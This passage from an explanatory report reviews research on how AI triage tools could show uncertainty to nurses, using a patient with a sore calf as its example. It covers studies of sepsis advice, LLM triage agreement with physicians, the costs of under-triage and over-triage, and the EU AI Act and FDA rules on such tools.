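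In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 members of the public the same GPT-4o-mini answers to eight difficult medical questions. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The other groups saw uncertainty shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

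None of the uncertainty displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading words by uncertainty made people agree with the model more. Showing a score for each step made them check other sources less, apparently because the answer seemed to have been checked already. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with accurate uncertainty scores, since models are often overconfident when wrong. This makes the result a fair test of current practice, but it doesn't show that accurate scores would also fail to help.

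Even an accurate confidence score may not help if the model is unsure about the same cases that people find hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied on the AI more when its confidence was high but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This could easily happen in triage. A nurse who sees a score of 60% beside the woman's message learns that the case is difficult, which the nurse may already know, but not what to do about it.

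Displaying uncertainty can also simply make people less sure. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 hospital staff felt less confident in their decisions when the scheduling tool displayed its uncertainty. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk reduced trust in chatbots among 500 people but did not make them more confident about when to rely on one. Lower confidence may be appropriate on a contested case, but it is a drawback when the nurse has forty other messages to answer.

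### Three ways to present the sore calf

A tool could show the nurse any of these:

- **One level:** "C: urgent appointment within 24–48 hours."
- **Two defensible levels:** "C or D: some physicians would arrange an urgent appointment, others would send her to the emergency department now."
- **One level and the fact that would change it:** "C, but D if she is short of breath or has chest pain. She has not mentioned either."

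The closest test of the first two comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give, and five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, but got no advice on one case, for comparison.

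| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best when shown a single recommendation, although the recommendations were poor. The difference was statistically significant only in comparison with showing them options to avoid, so the lead over showing several options or giving no advice could be chance. When the recommendation was bad, physicians often moved to a neighbouring treatment, and these choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Physicians who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether or not the options were good. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

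This is some evidence for showing one level, but the tasks differ. The sepsis physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments, so they could correct bad advice with a small adjustment. On a four-level triage scale, changing C by even one level sends the woman to hospital or lets her wait weeks. Two neighbouring triage levels may also be easier to compare than two or three different combinations of drugs and fluids.

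No experiment here tested the third version. The general idea is called a counterfactual explanation, which *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines as showing how a model's output would change if the inputs were different. The paper tested simpler displays with 35 clinicians, who made timed decisions about simulated injured children. The clinicians did better with a summary of the patient's information plus a recommendation than with no support. They did not do significantly better with the summary alone, but results with the two displays did not differ significantly from each other either.

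The better argument for naming the fact is indirect. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when context was missing, and many participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out important symptoms. A prompt to ask about breathing addresses both problems and, unlike a percentage, gives the nurse something to do.

Naming a deciding fact could also make bad advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) let 46 dermatology physicians revise their answers after seeing a model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But among physicians who had been right when the model was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer when no source seemed to support the model, and only 8 of 23 did when one seemed to. A plausible deciding fact might have the same effect. If the model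 named breathlessness but overlooked the woman's previous blood clot, the nurse might ask about breathlessness, hear a reassuring answer and ask nothing more.

For her original message, the third version still seems best, because there is a question she can answer. If she then replies that her breathing is normal, and physicians still disagree over a one-in-ten chance of a clot, the two-level version becomes more honest. Even then, the sepsis results suggest putting one level first, with the alternative beside it.

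Xu and colleagues' results favour having nurses record their own triage level before they see the model's. But Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which delaying recommendations made people less likely to accept both correct and incorrect ones.

### 39,375 patients with one label each

A hospital that wanted to use the fuller display only for ambiguous cases would first have to identify them, and ordinary triage records don't help much with that. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Twenty-five emergency physicians had assigned Emergency Severity Index levels as the patients arrived. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the physician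 had recorded them.

In the table, kappa is quadratic-weighted, and the last column shows how many levels more urgent the model was on average.

| Model | Kappa | Same level as physician | Average shift towards urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
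| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

Every model tended to choose more urgent levels, as the pooled models did on AcuityBench's ambiguous cases, but this did not make them safe. GPT-5 Instant chose slightly more urgent levels than the physicians, yet when asked who needed admission, it identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted.

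The sample is very large, but it has only one physician's label per patient, so it provides almost no information about ambiguity. If every patient in a department would divide physicians 60 to 40, a model that always picked the majority's level would match the recorded label 60% of the time. A model would also match 60% of the time if physicians would agree on every patient and it was plainly wrong about 40% of them. DeepSeek's 59.4% is compatible with either case, or with anything in between.

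The procedure in Thessaloniki also removed signs of doubt, because physicians who were unsure consulted a senior colleague and the comparison used only the resulting triage level. The physicians could also see the patients, while the models had only the notes, so some of the disagreement may come from information that was not written down.

If a second physician rated a few hundred of the same records without seeing the first label or any model's answer, the ratings would show how often two physicians disagree when given the same information as the models. Asking each model about those records several times would show whether its answers vary for the same patient. Adding more patients would not provide this information. If the hospital already used a model, the independent ratings would matter even more, because the model's suggestions would have influenced the recorded labels.

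### What each mistake costs

Which level a tool should put first in an ambiguous case depends on the harm of rating the case too urgent or not urgent enough. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, estimated the delays from under-triage (assigning too low a level of urgency) in 5,929 patients at 21 Californian emergency departments. All had a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, bleeding around the brain, or a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. An algorithm classified 36.7% of them as under-triaged, based on their records.

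| Time after arrival, in minutes | Correct level | Too low a level |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed: order for a head scan | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Brain bleed: order for blood-pressure medication | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Aortic tear: order for a chest scan | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Aortic tear: order for a beta-blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Aortic tear: total stay in the department | 295 | 359 |

Sax and colleagues acknowledge that a two-minute delay in ordering a head scan may not matter. The hour's delay for aortic tears is more worrying, because in earlier studies the death rate for one type was 0.5% to 2% per hour after symptoms began. For heart attacks, triage changed the time to the first tests by less than a minute. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for quickly recording the heart's electrical activity, which protected patients even when their triage level was wrong.

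These patients had all reached a hospital. Under-triage on the A to D scale could delay care far longer, since a patient who should have gone in that night might wait up to two days for an appointment. The study measured delays to care but did not test whether the under-triaged patients fared worse.

The harm from over-triage is harder to measure. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, warn that unnecessary prioritisation makes crowding worse, but they do not quantify the effect. The woman with the sore calf might spend a night in a waiting room unnecessarily, and someone sicker might wait longer because of her. A model used by millions could add far more of these visits than one cautious nurse, so erring towards urgency may be a poor policy overall even when it is sensible for an individual patient.

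### European and US rules

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to follow it.

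Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage. The date may therefore have changed, and hospitals can find the one that binds them in the current consolidated text. The classification depends on a system's intended use, so a general chatbot that nobody offers as a triage tool may fall outside it, even if patients use it for triage.

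The United States exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022, revised January 2026), the Food and Drug Administration recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, method and supporting evidence. It also recommends showing them the relevant facts about the individual patient and noting any that are missing.

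A display showing that the woman has not mentioned her breathing would fit that condition well. But the agency doubts that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent, so a tool for emergency triage may not qualify for the exemption. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

Neither set of rules expressly requires a tool to disclose that physicians would disagree, though the January 2026 revision comes closest. Under it, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The panel thought two options were appropriate for the woman with the sore calf.
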